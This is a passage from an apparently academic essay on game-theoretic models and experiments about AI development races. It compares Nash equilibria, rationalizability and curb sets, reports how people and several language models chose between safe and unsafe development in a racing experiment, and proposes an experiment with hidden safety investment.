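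The finding that two competitors are the worst case does not hold, because it compares only the most careful equilibria. Polborn notes an argument that firms would naturally coordinate on the best equilibrium, and observes that they would reach it if they moved one after another. But that would require later firms to see what earlier ones had done, and they can't when investment is hidden.

A careful equilibrium can survive a lot of doubt about whether the rival is being careful. Suppose two firms have α = 3, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and the risk of catastrophe is 50% if either firm imposes no restrictions. Both firms accepting a 10% risk is then an equilibrium. A firm will keep to this level if it thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that its rival is doing the same, even if it expects the rival to impose no restrictions otherwise. The firm would gain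 little by dropping its own restrictions if its rival had none, and would lose a lot if its rival was careful.

Waiting is much more fragile in Choi and colleagues' example with a 60% market share, where a firm will wait only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to wait. *Racing to Ruin* also has cases in which firms can either stop together or race forever, so predicting which they will do requires some account of what they expect.

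## How people and language models behave in experimental races

When firms could either stop together or race forever, what each firm does depends on what it expects the others to do. Models of the AI race rarely explain where those expectations come from, but experiments can at least show how people behave in a simple race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy.

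In each round, both companies choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company one step forward, and Unsafe moves it one and a half steps. Each company earns 1 if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it takes nine rounds on average. The company further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, worth £2, and they split it if they tie.

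A company that wins or ties may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything. A company that loses the race has no risk of a setback.

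### What the solution concepts predict

Suppose first that a company can only be always Safe or always Unsafe. If *r* is the maximum risk, its expected earnings over the whole race are:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − *r*) | 68 × (1 − *r*) |

Fernández Domingos and Han derive two thresholds from these numbers. Safe earns more against a safe rival when *r* is above about 0.515, and against an unsafe rival only when *r* is above about 0.921. The other solution concepts' predictions follow from the same thresholds.

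| Maximum risk | Pure Nash equilibria | Rationalizable choices | Minimal curb sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.515 | Both Unsafe | Unsafe only | Unsafe for both |
| Between 0.515 and 0.921 | Both Safe; both Unsafe | Safe and Unsafe, in any combination | Safe for both; Unsafe for both |
| Above 0.921 | Both Safe | Safe only | Safe for both |

In the top and bottom rows, one strategy strictly dominates the other, so all three concepts give the same prediction. In the middle row, each strategy is the only best reply to itself, so each forms a minimal curb set on its own. But a company can also rationally choose Safe while its rival chooses Unsafe, because it may have wrongly expected its rival to choose Safe.

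The 60% and 90% groups both fall in the middle row. In the 60% group, a company should choose Safe only if it thinks its rival is at least 68% likely to do so, but in the 90% group, 3% is enough. Companies that think their rivals are 50% likely to choose Safe would therefore all choose Unsafe in the 60% group and Safe in the 90% group.

Real participants can also change course during the race. Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's previous choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these added, Always Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, then Safe for the rest of the race, and win by half a step. At 10% and 60% risk, both companies choose Unsafe throughout in every equilibrium they find. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start with Safe and copy each other. A company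 using this strategy against a rival that always chooses Unsafe stays half a step behind, so it loses the prize but avoids the risk of a setback.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. The first was that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, participants chose it 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. The second was that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe, but the researchers found no significant relationship.

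The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. Even in this group, people chose Safe in more than a third of rounds, although no equilibrium at that risk level includes Safe choices.

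The other findings come from regressions that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. They cover 2,888 choices by 338 people. A positive coefficient in the table means a participant was more likely to choose Unsafe.

| What happened before the choice | Coefficient | Coefficient when the regression includes the first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rival had just chosen Unsafe | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) |
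| Participant was one step further ahead, after both had chosen Safe | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) |
| Change in the effect of being ahead if the participant had just chosen Unsafe | 0.448 (*p* = 0.016) | 0.466 (*p* = 0.011) |

For a participant who had just chosen Safe and was roughly level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe (coefficient 0.607). The effect is less certain in the preregistered analysis, where the coefficient is 0.282 and *p* is 0.057.

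The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After two Safe choices, people who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version and not significant in the other. When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, the coefficients add up to about +0.17, so people further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their coefficients describe associations. Each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the rival's last move may not have caused the response.

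The experiment does not test how people behave when investment is hidden, because both players saw each other's choice, earnings, risk and progress after every round. If they had seen nothing until the end, they could not have copied each other, but they could still have cheated. At a maximum risk of 90%, a company that secretly chooses Unsafe once against an always safe rival can expect to earn about 97, compared with 59 if it stays safe. The setback also harms only the company that suffers it, so a player's only reason to worry about a rival's recklessness was that it might make them lose the race.

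### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models and the people in the original experiment played this race. It tested two GPT models from OpenAI, three Gemini models from Google and two Claude models from Anthropic. Each model played against copies of itself, and neither copy saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

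Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. The table gives rates for whole races, but the figures for people exclude the first round.

| Player | Unsafe at 10% risk | Unsafe at 60% risk | Unsafe at 90% risk |
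|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, as a company that was 50% confident in its rival would. GPT-5-nano mostly chose Safe even at 10% risk, where always choosing Unsafe earns more than always choosing Safe against either kind of rival.

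GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to that of people, but it responded to different things. The rival's previous choice was by far the best predictor of what people did next. It was also the best predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, but one of the worst for GPT-5.4-nano. Individual models also varied less than people did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 race fit one of two of them. Part of this difference arises because running one model many times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning many people.

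It is unclear whether these models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Its choices sometimes changed when the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with letters, so the labels may influence how a model plays.

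Instructions mattered even more. Telling a model to act as a risk-taking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its Unsafe rate by 51 to 98 percentage points. The two GPT models showed no steady trend as the number of companies rose from three to five. These results suggest that if companies let language models plan their safety budgets, rivals would need to know both the model and its instructions to predict its choices.

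### Races in which companies copy success

Another group of models does not require companies to form conjectures about each other. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate a population of companies that race in pairs and copy strategies that do well. If a company earning *f* compares itself with one earning *g*, it adopts the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp[−β(*g* − *f*)]).

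β measures how strongly a company's success leads others to copy it. If β is 0, success has no effect, and a company copies half the time. Companies also occasionally try a strategy at random, so no strategy disappears for good.

The main prediction is a long-run frequency for each strategy. When random changes are rare, nearly all companies use the same strategy at any given time, and a strategy's frequency is the share of time that it is the dominant one. A frequency of 80% for Unsafe therefore doesn't mean that 80% of companies will be unsafe next year, or that a particular company has an 80% chance of being unsafe. As with learning that depends on rare mistakes, a one-time race might end before the long-run frequencies describe it well.

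Han and colleagues find that the result depends on how soon a company can win. Suppose the final prize is close enough to outweigh all earnings along the way, and an unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Let *r* be the probability that a setback costs an always unsafe company everything. Companies are collectively better off being safe if *r* is above 0.33, but imitation favours safety only if *r* is above 0.78. Han and colleagues see a case for regulation when *r* is between these values. If the prize is far away, safe strategies usually spread without regulation, and forcing companies to be safe can reduce total earnings when the risk is low.

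By their formulas, Safe becomes the best reply to a safe rival once *r* exceeds 0.67, so safety by both companies is then a minimal curb set. Imitation still favours Unsafe until *r* reaches 0.78, the point at which a company that thought its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe would switch to Safe. An agreement to be safe could therefore sustain itself between 0.67 and 0.78, but companies that merely copied successful companies would seldom reach it.

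*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds that unsafe conduct is much less common when a few companies compete with many others and most compete with only a few, but that arranging companies in a regular grid makes almost no difference.

Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of this type to explain their experiment. According to figures from Pham and colleagues, the model with strong imitation predicts Unsafe play of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% at the three risk levels, far from what people did. Its predictions are closer with weaker imitation and more random changes. The researchers chose the strategies and adjusted the model after seeing the data, so this closer fit is not an independent test. Imitation also fails when budgets stay hidden, as do the learning processes that lead to curb sets.

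### One or two steps of reasoning

In a race with hidden investments, companies have to think about their rivals instead of copying them. Most people do this for only a few steps, a pattern called level-*k* reasoning. The standard example is again the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, this time with numbers from 0 to 100. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) traces the idea to John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to contestants guessing which faces other contestants would find prettiest.

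A level-0 player picks at random, with an average of 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33, a level-2 player expects others to pick 33 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives a level-k player's pick as 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) illustrates level 1 with a player who thinks that others "will all go for a number of about 50–55" and suggests 35.

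Rosemarie Nagel reported an early experiment with the guessing game in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) reports that her participants' choices clustered around one or two steps of reasoning. It also reports that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein found that 84% of people in a different game made choices that fit levels 0 to 3. In a class described in Columbia University lecture slides, two-thirds of the average guess was 15.7, so the average was about 23.5, close to level 2.

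A person may pick a high number because they reason poorly or because they expect others to. The two-player version separates these explanations because the lower number always wins, so 0 is never worse than any other choice. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) therefore uses this version to identify people who are good at strategic reasoning.

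In the contest example with its minimum speed, two steps of reasoning bring a firm quite close to equilibrium. If level 0 goes at full speed, level 1 chooses a speed of 0.414 and level 2 chooses 0.351. If level 0 goes at the minimum speed of 0.01, they choose 0.090 and 0.224. A level-2 firm stays within the bounds left by two rounds of deletion, whatever a modeller assumes about level 0. If both firms reason at level 2, the probability of disaster is between 22% and 35%, compared with 33% in equilibrium. Limited reasoning matters much less here than in the guessing game, where level 2 is 22 points away from equilibrium.

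In the three-level example, every higher level chooses Full if level 0 does, but no higher level chooses Full if level 0 chooses None or Some. The Columbia slides criticise the modeller's freedom to choose what level 0 does, and cite an experiment by Georganas and colleagues in which people's levels in one game did not predict their levels in another. An estimate of how deeply a manager reasons about prices may therefore be a poor guide to how deeply she reasons about safety.

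Level-*k* players make perfect best replies to mistaken conjectures. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, assumes the opposite: players' conjectures are correct, but their replies contain errors. In the usual version, the probability of each choice is proportional to

exp(λ × its expected payoff).

If λ is 0, players choose at random, and as λ grows they make fewer mistakes. In the guessing game, some players pick high numbers by mistake and others allow for this, so even careful players have a reason to pick a number above 0.

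In the three-level example, random players choose Full a third of the time. If None and Some are equally likely, a firm expects a payoff of 2 from either and only 1.67 from Full, so more careful players choose Full less often. In the equilibrium that develops from random play, the probability of Full falls to 10% when λ is 1 and about 3% when λ is 1.5. By λ = 1.5 there is also an equilibrium in which both firms choose Full about 97% of the time, so allowing for mistakes doesn't settle whether the firms will trust each other.

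### An experiment with hidden investment

To test the solution concepts on hidden safety investments, researchers would have to ask people what they expect their rivals to do and then show them nothing about those rivals. Participants could play several short games, each against a different anonymous rival, and learn the results only at the end. Before the games, they would take a test on the payoffs. One game should have a dominant choice, so researchers can separate people who misunderstand the game from those who doubt their rivals.

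In each game, participants would choose a level of safety investment and state the probability of each choice their rival might make. They would also guess what probabilities the rival had stated about them. Researchers could reward accurate answers, and pay each person for either a choice or an answer, picked at random, so that nobody could use one to insure against losing money on the other. Since answering these questions may make people think harder, half the participants should choose their investment before answering.

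The games must also have payoffs for which the concepts predict different things:

| Game | Nash equilibrium | Rationalizability | Minimal curb sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest example with minimum speed | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Three-level example | Full for both, or one of two mixtures | Any combination | Full for both, or any combination of None and Some |
| Three-level example without Full | None and Some equally often | Any combination | Any combination |
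| Basu and Weibull's game whose equilibrium omits a strategy | Nobody chooses the omitted strategy | Anybody may choose it | Anybody may choose it |

The contest would show whether people reason far enough to approach 1/3, but it cannot distinguish the three concepts. The three-level example distinguishes curb sets from rationalizability, because only rationalizability allows one firm to choose Full, confident that its rival will too, when the rival actually chooses None. The last two games distinguish Nash equilibrium from the other two concepts. With 400 choices between None and Some, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, small enough to detect a clear departure from an even split.

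Rationalizability allows every choice in the three-level example, so choices alone could never contradict it, but choices combined with stated conjectures could. If people often chose Full while stating only a 20% chance that their rivals would, they would not be making best replies, and every concept that assumes best replies would fail. If they made best replies to wrong conjectures, this would count against Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium. If nearly everyone gave None and Some a combined probability of more than 60% and nobody chose Full, curb sets would explain the result without requiring people to know how their rivals would divide their choices between the two.

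A second group could learn after each game whether that rival had chosen Full, as a safety certificate would show. If play in this group stabilized, cases where only one firm chose Full should become rare, while None and Some could continue to alternate.

Researchers could also repeat Fernández Domingos and Han's race without showing participants their rivals' choices or progress. If participants were still more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so, they could not be responding to the rival's choice. Both players might instead be growing bolder as the race went on. If the pattern disappeared, that would support the view that people respond to what they see their rivals do.
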